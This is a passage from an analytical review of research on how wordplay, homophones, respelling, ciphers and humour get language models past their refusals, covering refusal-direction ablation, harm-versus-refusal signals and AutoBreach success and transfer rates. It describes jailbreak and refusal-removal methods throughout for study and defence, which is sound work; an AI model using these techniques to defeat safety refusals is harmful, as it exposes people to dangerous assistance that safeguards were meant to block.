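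Word order matters too, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "How much flower goes into a loaf of bread?", "bread" comes after "flower", so it can't change the representation of "flower". The model can combine the two only at "bread" or a later token, such as the question mark. A researcher who examined only the disguised word could miss where the model works out its meaning.

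Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, works out a disguised word. Their method identifies features, which are internal patterns that respond to a recognizable concept, and maps how some features activate others to produce a particular output token. They gave the model a request that spelled out the name of a weapon with spaces between the letters. The model joined the letters into the word, the word activated features related to weapons, and those activated features for harmful requests and refusals. Chen and Lindsey present the work as preliminary.

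They also found that spacing out the letters of the weapon's name made the model more likely to refuse. It refused even a harmless question about how to detect the weapon, which it answered when they wrote the name normally or hid it in the first letters of other words. The model recovered the name from both disguises, so recovering it can't have decided whether the model refused.

Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spaced letters resembled jailbreaks the model had seen in refusal training, but they found no direct evidence for this. When they traced the harmful-request features backwards, they mostly reached parts of the computation that their method could not explain. The idea would fit Peng and colleagues' language games, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused far more often when the disguise put digits or symbols into words.

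Chen and Lindsey used interventions to test one part of their account. The model had refused the harmless question and wrongly described it as a request to create the weapon. When they suppressed the features for the weapon's name, the refusal became about identifying people. Suppressing the refusal features made the model correctly describe the question as one about detection. Both sets of features therefore affect the wording of the refusal, but the experiment doesn't show why the model began to refuse.

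A model can also recover a word without understanding what the user wants done with it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined a disguised request that the same model partly answered. According to Chen and Lindsey's summary, the model was willing to comply when it had recognized the weapon but not that the user was asking how to make one. A baking assistant might likewise work out that "ruolf" means flour without yet connecting the word to "how much" in the user's question.

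The longer study also suggests where that connection happens. Refusal training appears to have combined many narrower concepts, which the model had learned from ordinary text, into general "harmful request" features. These features often respond at the line break between the user's request and the reply, after the model has read the whole request. In the jailbreak, one set of features pushed the model to comply while another pushed it to refuse. The study's examples all come from cases where the method worked, so other refusals may not follow the same pattern.

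### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for a simpler summary of how a model's internal state differs when it refuses. They ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For every layer, they recorded the representations of the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. At each of these positions they then calculated:

r = (average x over the harmful prompts) − (average x over the harmless prompts)

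If we think of each representation as a point in space, r is an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. The calculation gives one arrow for each combination of layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues considered only arrows that caused refusals when added and barely changed responses to harmless prompts when removed, and chose the one whose removal reduced refusals most. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing an arrow might only stop the model from writing the words that begin a refusal.

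The direction of the chosen arrow is the refusal direction. With r̂ standing for the same arrow shortened or lengthened to a length of 1, the two interventions are:

adding: x becomes x + r

removing: x becomes x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how strongly the refusal direction is present in x. To calculate it, we multiply each number in r̂ by the matching number in x and add the results.

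Real representations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the baking assistant's average representation is (4, 5) for questions about flour and (1, 1) for other baking questions. Then r is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The refusal direction has a strength of 6.4 in the average for flour questions and 1.4 in the average for other baking questions. If the question about "ruolf" produces (1.5, 2), the strength is only 2.5, and the assistant would probably answer. Adding r would raise it to 7.5, and the assistant would probably refuse. Removing the refusal direction from the average for flour questions leaves (0.16, −0.12), which has a strength of zero in that direction.

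In the real models, removing the direction greatly reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This is causal evidence because Arditi and colleagues changed the models' internal state but not the prompts.

Removing the direction didn't always disable refusals completely. In a separate test with 159 harmful requests, permanently removing it raised their success rate on Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. On Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 0% to only 22.6% with the model's usual system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but reached 79.9% without any system prompt. Arditi and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to larger or proprietary models.

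Later work has complicated the claim that there is a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including cases where the model lacks an ability or the user's request is too vague. The directions differed, although those for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest. Adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. These results suggest that one direction can be enough to control refusal, but that models have more than one.

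It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could stand for harm or danger, or for nothing that has a simple description. This is partly because they compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, and the models refused nearly all of the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formula on two newer open models but compares refused prompts with non-refused ones. The two comparisons differ because a model can answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

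### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request because it doesn't internally represent the request as harmful, or because it does but answers anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish these cases in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared each model's internal activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last formatting token between the request and the answer.

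The formatting tokens contribute to refusals. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the refusal rate for plain harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2.

Zhao and colleagues then looked at requests the model handled wrongly. When it answered a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request mostly resembled its state for other harmful requests. By the end of the formatting tokens, it resembled the state for harmless requests that the model had answered. The pattern was reversed when the model refused a harmless request. Suppose the baking assistant refuses to discuss the weather in Flour Bluff, a district of Corpus Christi, Texas. Its state would look like the one for a harmless question at the end of the question, then like the one for a forbidden question just before the answer.

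These resemblances are correlations, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened. They calculated a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the formatting tokens, again by subtracting averages. Adding either one made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. The harm direction worked best at layer 9, where it caused refusals 94% of the time, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where it caused them 100% of the time. Since both directions cause refusals, this result alone doesn't show that they represent different things.

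In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a harmless request, adding the harm direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, subtracting the harm direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harm direction therefore affects the model's judgement of whether a request is harmful, while the refusal direction mostly affects whether the model refuses.

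Training can also change one signal without much effect on the other. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on up to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The model began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harm signal at the end of those requests barely changed.

Because the signals are separate, a model can give the same answer to a disguised request for different reasons. The table shows this for a question about "ruolf". Zhao and colleagues did not measure these cases, so the rows are inferred from their results.

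| What happens with "ruolf" | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't decode it | Weak | Weak | Confused or off topic |
| It decodes the word but doesn't register that the question is forbidden | Weak | Weak | Forbidden answer |
| It registers that the question is forbidden but doesn't refuse | Strong | Weak | Forbidden answer |
| It registers that the question is forbidden and refuses | Strong | Strong | Refusal |
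| It reacts to the odd spelling alone | Weak | Strong | Refusal |

We can't tell from a weak refusal signal whether the assistant understood the question. The harm signal can help, which is why some defences read it directly. An assistant that answers a disguised question because it didn't recognize it as forbidden needs to get better at recognizing such questions, while one that recognized the question and answered anyway needs to act on what it recognized.

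Zhao and colleagues studied optimized strings of characters added to a request, templates wrapped around it, and persuasive rewordings. They did not test wordplay, so their results don't show which row is most common. With the first two methods, the refusal signal generally fell while the harm signal sometimes stayed high. With persuasion, the harm signal sometimes fell too. Persuasion is the only one of the three that changes the words of the request itself, as wordplay does, so the harm signal may also be weak for wordplay. This is only a guess, because a persuasive argument is very different from a reversed word.

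### Do different jailbreaks have the same effect inside?

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky looked for a common mechanism across 25 types of jailbreak, including leetspeak and the removal of vowels. For a given type, they calculated a jailbreak vector, which is the average difference between the model's internal state when it reads a request with the jailbreak and when it reads the plain request. For leetspeak, this would be the average change caused by respelling requests, as when "flour" becomes "f10ur" in the baking example.

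When Ball and colleagues subtracted the vector for one type of jailbreak from the model's internal state, other types also became less effective. This is causal evidence that the vectors have something in common. Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks may work through similar internal mechanisms.

Subtracting one jailbreak type's vector could counteract another type even if the two weaken refusal for different reasons. If a jailbreak weakens the refusal direction, its vector points partly away from refusal, so subtracting it pushes the model back towards refusing. Arditi and colleagues showed that such a push can make a model refuse even harmless requests.

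Ball and colleagues also measured whether jailbreaks lower the model's internal signal of harm. Successful types of jailbreak often did, but the size of the drop did not correspond to how well a type worked. This part of the study is correlational, so it doesn't show that the drop caused the model to answer. Zhao and colleagues list Ball and colleagues' study among those that assumed the refusal direction represents harm. They say a reading taken at the end of the prompt mostly reflects refusal. If so, the drop might mean only that the model was about to answer.

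Leetspeak succeeded on only 7–19% of requests and vowel removal on 4–18%, so Ball and colleagues left both wordplay methods out of the vector experiments and the harm analysis. The study therefore gives no evidence about whether more successful wordplay methods share a mechanism with other jailbreaks.

Arditi and colleagues studied one jailbreak, an optimized string of characters added to the end of a request, in the small model Qwen 1.8B. They tested 128 harmful requests on their own, with this string, and with a random string of the same length. The optimized string reduced the model's activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while the random string left it high.

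Arditi and colleagues then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. With the optimized string attached, these heads took much less information from the request and much more from the string, even though the harmful words were still there in plain text. The added tasks in WordGame+, the puzzle attack described earlier, could conceivably have a similar effect, but Arditi and colleagues studied only one string on one model. They also didn't test whether reversing the shift in attention would restore the refusal.

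### A meaning that appears only in later layers

*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) examines a disguise much closer to wordplay, in which the surrounding text gives an ordinary word a new meaning. It finds that this text can move the word's internal representation from its usual meaning towards a harmful one. In the baking example, the model would represent "snow" as weather in the early layers and as flour in the later ones.

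Their main measurement covers 29 requests that Llama 3 8B failed to refuse. They copied the word's representation at each of the model's 32 layers into a separate short text designed to make the model name whatever the representation stood for. The model was more likely to name the innocent word when the representation came from an early layer, and the harmful one when it came from a later layer. The innocent meaning still dominated at layer 12, where Arditi and colleagues had found this model's refusal direction.

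Yona and colleagues also looked at one example in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, using a cruder method that converts an intermediate representation straight into the most likely next token. Among the layers they list, the harmful word first appeared at layer 55 at the disguised word's own position, and at layer 40 at the small word just before it. Because this method shows a predicted next token, the layer 40 result may mean that the model was predicting the harmful word would come next, not that the small word's meaning had changed.

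Yona and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend mostly on representations in the early layers, before the harmful meaning has formed. They compare this to a security flaw in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. This is possible because each layer passes its results only to later layers, so a meaning that forms at layer 20 can't change what happened at layer 12. If the baking assistant's refusal signal depended on layer 12, and "snow" still meant weather there, the signal would stay weak even though the assistant understood the question in later layers.

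The model can get another chance to refuse while it is writing its answer. If it writes the word "flour", that word enters the first layer as an ordinary, undisguised token. This follows from how models generate text, but Yona and colleagues did not study it. Even then, the model may not refuse, because Qi and colleagues' experiments with partly written answers showed that a model often continues to comply once it has started.

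Yona and colleagues' second explanation is that the word's representation contains both meanings at once. There may be enough of the harmful meaning for the model to answer but not enough to trigger a refusal. Gemma 3 27B refused more often when it was given more context for the new meaning, which supports this explanation. The timing explanation would have to assume that the extra context makes the harmful meaning form in earlier layers.

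Neither explanation has causal support yet. Copying a representation into another text reveals what the representation contains, but it doesn't test what makes the model refuse. A more direct test would be to insert the harmful meaning into the early layers and see whether the model starts to refuse. The study also covered only 29 requests, all of which the model failed to refuse. If refused requests show the same late shift in meaning, timing can't explain why the model refuses some requests and not others.

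Layer 12 is also weak evidence of where the model decides to refuse. Arditi and colleagues found their most effective direction at that layer, but they removed that direction from every layer. They also found it in the tokens after the request, while Yona and colleagues measured the disguised word itself. Zhao and colleagues' experiments do suggest a similar part of Llama 3 8B, since adding their refusal direction worked best at layer 11.

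In other models, the refusal signal appears at different depths. Zhao and colleagues found a strong signal only in the later layers of Llama 2 7B. Arditi and colleagues selected refusal directions from layers between 26% of the way through the model, in Llama 2 70B, and 78%, in Qwen 72B. If the attack works because the word changes meaning too late to trigger a refusal, it should work less well on models whose refusals depend on later layers. Yona and colleagues tested the attack on Llama, Gemma, GPT and Claude models, but they did not compare its success with the depth of each model's refusal signal.

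## Do puns and homophones themselves get past refusals?

There is some evidence that respelling words by sound can get past refusals, but there is very little on true puns and homophones. The most direct test on chat models is the study of mixed Hindi and English mentioned earlier, which didn't test respelling alone. Most other research on sound-based disguises tests whether a model can recognize an offensive post, which is a different task from refusing a request.

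A homophone also comes with less explanation than many other disguises. Peng and colleagues stated the rule of each language game in their prompts, and Yona and colleagues used the surrounding text to give a code word its new meaning. When a user asks how much "flower" goes into a loaf of bread, with no explanation, the model has to notice that the word doesn't fit, know that "flour" sounds the same, and settle on that reading.

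### How a text model knows what words sound like

A language model's tokens don't encode pronunciation. "Flour" and "flower" sound the same in many accents, but the model receives them as different tokens with no built-in link. It has to learn that they sound alike from text, presumably from sources such as rhymes, dictionaries and common spelling mistakes.

In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) examined how much a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, learns about sound in this way. They trained a simple classifier to predict the speech sounds in a word from the list of numbers that represents its token before the first layer. The classifier was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% with random numbers instead.

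English spelling reveals a lot about pronunciation, so the classifier may have relied partly on traces of spelling. A second experiment tested whether the model uses this information. McLaughlin and colleagues asked for words that rhyme with a given word, and changed that word's representation E as follows:

new E = E + c(μ − ξ)

Here ξ is the classifier's direction for the vowel in the word, μ is its direction for a different vowel, and c sets the strength of the change. As c increased, the model tended to suggest words with the new vowel instead.

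They also found an attention head that carries a word's sound to the place where the model writes the rhyme. For "clean", the tokens it promoted included a Hindi token pronounced "een". Hindi has its own script, so shared letters can't explain that match.

The model therefore encodes some information about how words sound, at least for words that fit in one token. A respelling such as "flowur" would probably take several tokens. Also, a model that can produce a rhyme on request may still not check for sound-alikes when a user asks about bread.

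### Do models understand puns?

Tests with puns come closer to that problem, because the model has to find a second meaning that the text never spells out. Zangari, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whether short texts contained a pun. They used existing collections and a new set of 128 puns, each paired with a similar text that had no pun. They scored the models by F1:

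F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of texts the model labelled as puns that were puns, and recall is the share of the puns that it found. GPT-4o's best score was 93.0% on the main existing collection and 86.9% on the new set. With no definition or examples in the prompt, the seven models scored 71–80% on the new set, only modestly better than the 67% a model would score by calling every text a pun.

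Models can score well on older puns by recognizing familiar patterns. Many of these puns follow templates, such as jokes that begin "Old ... never die". RoBERTa, a smaller model that Zangari and colleagues trained on the existing collection, scored 92.5% on that collection but only 64.0% on the new puns. Even GPT-4o, in one example, still found a pun after Zangari and colleagues had removed it by replacing the double-meaning word with "ukulele".

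Naming the hidden word is harder for models than spotting a pun. *PunGraph* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, often suggested words that didn't sound like the pun word at all. Larger models do better. According to *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025), some explain puns as well as people do, although models commonly pick the wrong word or say too little about the two meanings.

*Words at Play* (2026) found that models that take speech as input also have trouble with puns. Most recognized spoken puns more often than chance but struggled to identify the exact pun word. They worked out the hidden word much more often when the two words sounded identical than when they sounded only similar. The paper also cites an estimate that homophones make up 2–3% of English vocabulary, so an attacker limited to exact homophones would have few words to work with.

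These tests may underestimate how well a model would decode a disguised request. "How much flower goes into a loaf of bread?" makes sense only if "flower" means "flour", and an assistant can answer it without labelling or explaining the pun.

### Respelling by sound in Hindi and English

The direct test on chat models is *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, by Darpan Aswal and Siddharth Jaiswal. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed-language text, lists it under an earlier title that begins "Haet Bhasha aur Diskrimineshun". Aswal and Jaiswal argue that models see many informal online spellings, such as "dezain" for "design", in their first round of training, while refusal training mostly uses standard spellings. Their argument applies the mismatched generalization hypothesis to sound.

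The researchers prepared three versions of 460 harmful prompts. The first posed the request in English as a hypothetical. The second mixed in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, and the third also respelled sensitive words by sound. The researchers ran every prompt on four models at six levels of randomness and used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers. The table also shows how many of the non-refusals addressed the original question.

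| Model | Success: English | Success: mixed | Success: mixed and respelled | On topic: mixed | On topic: mixed and respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 25% | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 98% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 94% | 74% |

Respelling raised the success rate by 25 percentage points on GPT-4o mini and 28 on Llama, both of which still interpreted the questions correctly. It lowered the success rate on Gemma and Mistral, and far fewer of their answers were on topic. Those two models probably misinterpreted the respelled questions, much like the weak decoder described earlier. Mistral also had few refusals to get past, since it answered two-thirds of the English prompts.

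The gains on GPT-4o mini and Llama are the best evidence that a sound-based disguise can weaken refusals, but the disguise may not be the only cause. In one of the paper's examples, the respelling step also replaced "discrimination" and several ordinary English words with Hindi ones. Aswal and Jaiswal did not report a version that respelled words in an otherwise normal English request.

The hypothetical framing matters too, because every version in the table has it. Aswal and Jaiswal's results for another attack, which mixes words from many languages, give some idea of its effect. Adding the same framing raised that attack's success rate by 11–16 points, depending on the model.

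Role-play made the respelled prompts less effective on the two more resistant models. When Aswal and Jaiswal put the prompts inside well-known role-play templates, the success rate dropped from 50% to between 0% and 18% on GPT-4o mini, and from 63% to between 0% and 21% on Llama. Combining techniques had helped the Base64 attacks in *Jailbroken*, but here the templates may have triggered refusals of prompts that would otherwise have worked.

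All four of these text models are old. The paper bases its claim about newer systems on requests for harmful images. Mixing in Hindi and respelling words both raised the success rate on Nano Banana Pro, an image generator based on Gemini 3 Pro. On Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, mixing in Hindi sharply reduced the success rate of requests without a jailbreak template, and respelling reversed only a little of that drop.

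### Is tokenization to blame?

Aswal and Jaiswal trace the problem to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Llama 3 8B's tokenizer keeps "hate" as one token but splits "haet" into "ha" and "et", neither of which suggests anything harmful. They argue that these fragments don't trigger a refusal, even though the model later identifies the word.

To test this, Aswal and Jaiswal estimated how much each token in a prompt contributed to a typical refusal. Harmful words in standard spelling contributed strongly, and the fragments much less. But they chose prompts for which respelling had worked and mixing alone mostly hadn't, so the analysis doesn't show whether the contribution also drops when the model refuses. In their main example, one of the two harmful words had been translated into Hindi, which would break up the English token regardless of how the new word sounded.

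Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They trained a classifier at each layer to tell harmful English prompts from harmless ones, then applied it to the respelled versions. The classifiers did no better than chance at the start, reached about 99% accuracy in layers 7–17, and fell back to chance from layer 24 on. By layer 7, the model seems to have put back together what the tokenizer had broken up.

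Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that the information needed for safety is lost after layer 17. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that adding the refusal direction to the same model worked best at layer 11, where the classifier could still separate the respelled prompts almost perfectly. The classifier may also have learned something other than harm, because the harmless prompts came from a general-purpose collection and covered different subjects from the harmful ones.

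As a further test, they froze the layers up to 17 and trained the later ones to respond to respelled prompts as the original model had responded to the English versions. On a separate set of automatically respelled prompts, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 22%. This is encouraging as a remedy but weaker evidence about the cause, because training a model to copy its answers to the English prompts would probably make it refuse more often wherever the original fault lay.

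### Disguised posts in Chinese

Researchers have studied sound-based disguise much more closely in content moderation, where users swap words for sound-alikes to keep automatic systems from removing their posts. *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* (2023) describes an earlier study in which respelling words by sound caused BERT, a language model that predates modern chatbots, to misclassify mixed-language text.

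In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 posts from the Chinese platform RedNote that replace characters with sound-alikes, which can be other characters, Latin letters, numerals or a combination. Half of the posts are offensive. The rest are playful or contain accidental errors, so a model can't do well by flagging every odd spelling.

OpenAI's o3-mini had the best F1 score of the seven models, at 0.672. Flagging every post would have scored 0.667. F1 doesn't show how a model's errors split between false alarms and misses. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 6 of the 250 harmless posts and missed 141 of the 250 offensive ones.

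Posts that swapped one character for another were the hardest to judge. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.574 on these and 0.891 on posts that used Latin letters. Of the four types, swapping characters is the closest to writing "flower" for "flour", because the replacement has its own ordinary meaning.

Asking the models to reason step by step made them miss more offensive posts. GPT-4o missed 157 this way, including an insult that literally reads as a remark about a building sheltered from the wind. GPT-4o checked for homophones in its written reasoning and found none.

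Supplying the pronunciation worked better, so working out how a character sounds is part of the difficulty. But when Guo and colleagues added the text in Pinyin, which writes Mandarin in Latin letters, GPT-4o still missed 125 of the offensive posts, or half of them.

Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied a milder use of the same trick, in which some Chinese-speaking customers hide complaints in online reviews so that only certain readers will understand them. The phrase in the title works because the Mandarin for "not tasty", said quickly, sounds like the words for "newspaper eat". Wan and colleagues found 900 coded reviews among the 7,744 they labelled.

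They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to identify the type of code in each review. It scored 0.47 on homophones that form an ordinary phrase, such as "fried chicken" for "super", and 0.59 on those that form nonsense, such as "grey often" for "very". As in Guo and colleagues' study, a disguise was harder to identify when it looked like normal text.

A model may still understand a disguise that it can't identify. Wan and colleagues had models predict each review's star rating and measured the average squared difference from the real rating. GPT-5-mini's error was 0.68 on coded reviews and 0.55 when Wan and colleagues replaced the code with its meaning. DeepSeek-V3.2's errors were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.82. Among the sound-based types, ordinary-phrase homophones produced GPT-5-mini's smallest error. The models may have inferred the rating from the rest of the review, but context can also reveal the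 meaning of a disguised request.

### What carries over to refusals

A disguised insult gets past moderation if human readers understand it and the model doesn't, but a disguised request works as a jailbreak only if the model understands it. If GPT-4o missed those posts because it couldn't recover the insults, it would also have been unable to answer many requests disguised the same way, so on that evidence alone, Chinese homophones would make rather poor jailbreaks.

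Another difference is that researchers in the moderation studies tell the model to decide whether a post is offensive, whereas a chatbot has to notice by itself that a request is harmful while trying to answer it.

The moderation results apply more directly to separate filters that screen requests before a chatbot receives them. If the filter misses a disguise that the chatbot understands, the request reaches the chatbot with its meaning intact. In Aswal and Jaiswal's tests, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 61% of the English prompts but only about 7% of the mixed and respelled ones, which GPT-4o mini nearly always understood. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of respelling from that of Hindi.

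Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in *SinoGlyphBench*, but they disguised the shape of characters, not their sound. They split Chinese characters into their components or replaced parts of them with look-alike symbols from other scripts. People could still identify the original character 99% of the time. On the disguised text, the 12 models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, repeated 75.7% of the correct decisions they had made on the undisguised text. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 percentage points, because the disguise also turned some wrong decisions into right ones.

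The models missed harmful posts 6.1 points more often and wrongly flagged other posts 4.7 points more often. Disguising only the words that decided whether a post was harmful left 77.3% of the correct decisions intact, while disguising only the rest of the text left 81.6%. Strange-looking text can evidently cause errors even when the important words are undisguised. A jailbreak that makes a whole prompt look unusual might benefit from this as well as from hiding the harmful word.

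Wang and colleagues also had each model write out the text it saw and the message it thought the writer intended before judging the post. This separates decoding from judgement, which most jailbreak studies don't do. In 26.5–38.9% of responses, depending on how closely the wording had to match, the model recovered the message and then judged it wrongly. This combination could be dangerous in a chatbot. Many of these errors probably had nothing to do with the disguise, though, because on a smaller, balanced set of undisguised posts the models agreed with the correct labels only about 65% of the time.

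### Jokes without a hidden meaning

A prompt can be humorous without disguising anything. In *Bypassing Safety Guardrails in LLMs Using Humor*, Cisneros-Velarde (2025) kept each harmful request word for word and placed it in a joking frame that attributed it to a character. The model had nothing to decode, so any success came from the frame and its tone.

The table gives the success rates on the 520 AdvBench requests for the most effective character, a chicken.

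| Model | Plain request | Joking frame | Same frame without the humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.7% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 31.7% | 1.4% |
| Mixtral | 21.7% | 41.5% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2% | 56.5% | 3.3% |

The version without the humour shows that speaking for a chicken wasn't enough, but it is an imperfect control. The phrases that Cisneros-Velarde removed suggested secrecy as well as amusement, and either could have made the models more willing to answer. On Mixtral, the frame without those phrases did much worse than the plain request, so it may have confused the model or made the request seem less serious.

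Cisneros-Velarde suggests that refusal training included too few humorous conversations. This would again be mismatched generalization, in tone rather than spelling. Adding more humour generally didn't make the jailbreak more successful. One variant put a joke with a pun on the name Mark before the request. Its success rate was lower than that of the original first-person frame in seven of the twelve combinations of model and request set, the same in three and higher in two.

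## Does one wordplay rule work on many requests and many models?

Researchers use "universal" for three claims about jailbreaks. One is that a single rule works on many requests to the same model. Another is that a single rule works on many models. The weakest is that every model is vulnerable to some rule, even if the rule differs from model to model.

An invented example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose two bakeries have each trained an assistant to refuse questions about flour, yeast and thyme. A user tries replacing words with homophones ("flower", "time") and spelling them backwards ("ruolf", "tsaey", "emyht").

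| Assistant | Rule | Flour | Yeast | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bakery | Homophone | Works | No homophone | Works |
| First bakery | Reversal | Refused | Works | Refused |
| Second bakery | Homophone | Refused | No homophone | Refused |
| Second bakery | Reversal | Works | Works | Works |

Reversal works on both bakeries' assistants, but on the first it works for only one ingredient. Homophones work for two ingredients on the first assistant and for none on the second. Each assistant has at least one rule that works for two or more ingredients.

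A user who can switch rules gets all three answers from the first assistant, which neither rule achieves alone. In general:

success rate when the attacker picks a rule for each request ≥ success rate of the best single rule

A study that looks for a new rule whenever one fails can therefore report a much higher success rate than one that fixes the rule in advance.

### One rule for many requests

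Chen and colleagues tested AutoBreach, their automatic method, in April 2024 on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. Their headline average success rate of about 82% comes from searching separately for each request, with up to 30 queries each. They also reported results for reusing one rule per model, taking the rule that had needed the fewest queries on that model and applying it to the rest of the requests.

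The table compares the two results with two other methods that reuse a fixed approach. One is the cipher jailbreak described earlier, without its usual system prompt. The other is DeepInception, which sets the request inside a story.

| Model | AutoBreach, searching for each request | AutoBreach, one reused rule | Cipher | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 94% | 36% | 30% | 28% |
| Llama 2 | 62% | 18% | 16% | 12% |
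| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 52% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 38% | 12% | 14% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 42% | 18% | 8% |
| Bing Chat | 68% | 40% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-4 website | 76% | – | – | – |

On the six models with both results, the average success rate falls from 83% with a search to 38% with one rule. Reused rules did much better than the cipher on the commercial models, but the difference was only three requests out of 50 on Vicuna and one on Llama 2.

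The rules may be less narrow than the drop to 38% suggests. Chen and colleagues chose each rule because it had worked quickly, so another rule might have worked on more requests. The search also had many more tries at each request than the reused rule, which presumably had one. Some of the 83% may therefore come from repeated tries rather than from finding a rule that suited the request better.

Some evidence suggests that different rules were useful for different requests. Of the 45 successes on GPT-4 Turbo (a 90% success rate), 21 came from reversing letters, 12 from the Caesar cipher, and 12 from other rules.

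None of the reused rules is universal as Chen and colleagues define the term. Under their definition, a rule that works on one request must also get a perfect score on every other request to the same model, whether the attacker uses the website or the programming interface. The rule doesn't have to work on other companies' models, so a universal rule could still be useless on them.

The results support the more modest claim that a letter game or code is easier to reuse than a scenario written for one request. When Chen and colleagues reused prompts from PAIR and TAP, two automated methods that they class as role-playing, the success rate was only 2–20%. But DeepInception, which is also a role-playing method, did nearly as well as the cipher.

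This makes it even harder to see why their comparison table marks the cipher method as not universal. The same table marks DeepInception as universal, although the cipher worked on one to five more requests than DeepInception did on five of the six models. Whether someone wrote a prompt for one request or for many seems to matter more here than whether it uses role-play or wordplay.

Several of Peng and colleagues' language games used a fixed rule and did better than AutoBreach's, although the prompts for those games also told the models not to refuse.

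The AutoBreach figures also depend on GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. When volunteers assessed the answers from the case-by-case search, the success rates generally fell, and the highest was 72%, on GPT-3.5.

### Moving a rule to another model

To test transfer, Chen and colleagues randomly chose 20 AutoBreach rules they had found on Claude 3 and 20 found on GPT-4 Turbo, then tried them on other models. They did the same with prompts from PAIR and TAP. In each pair of figures below, the first is for rules or prompts found on Claude 3 and the second is for those found on GPT-4 Turbo.

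| Model attacked | AutoBreach | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 40%, 45% | 55%, 45% | 60%, 45% |
| Llama 2 | 15%, 10% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30%, 45% | 25%, 35% | 30%, 45% |
| Claude 3 | –, 60% | –, 40% | –, 45% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50%, – | 40%, – | 35%, – |
| Bing Chat | 45%, 40% | 30%, 35% | 30%, 40% |

AutoBreach's rules transferred better than the role-playing prompts to Claude 3, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. The role-playing prompts transferred at least as well to Vicuna, and TAP matched AutoBreach on GPT-3.5. With samples of 20, a single rule or prompt accounts for 5 percentage points, so most of these differences are too small to show that wordplay transfers better in general.

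The success rates also count a transfer as successful if any of ten attempts worked. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, a 60% success rate would mean about 9% per attempt, and a 10% rate about 1%. A rule that works about once in eleven attempts may still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, but it is not universal in the everyday sense.

Only 10–15% of the rules transferred to Llama 2, so at most two or three in each set of 20 could have worked on every model.

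On the four models that Chen and colleagues attacked with both sets of AutoBreach rules, the rules found on Claude 3 averaged 32.5% and those found on GPT-4 Turbo averaged 35%. These results don't support their suggestion that rules found on Claude 3 transfer better overall.

The language games were also uneven across models, with look-alike symbols usually working on GPT-4o but rarely on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

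### Verse on 25 models

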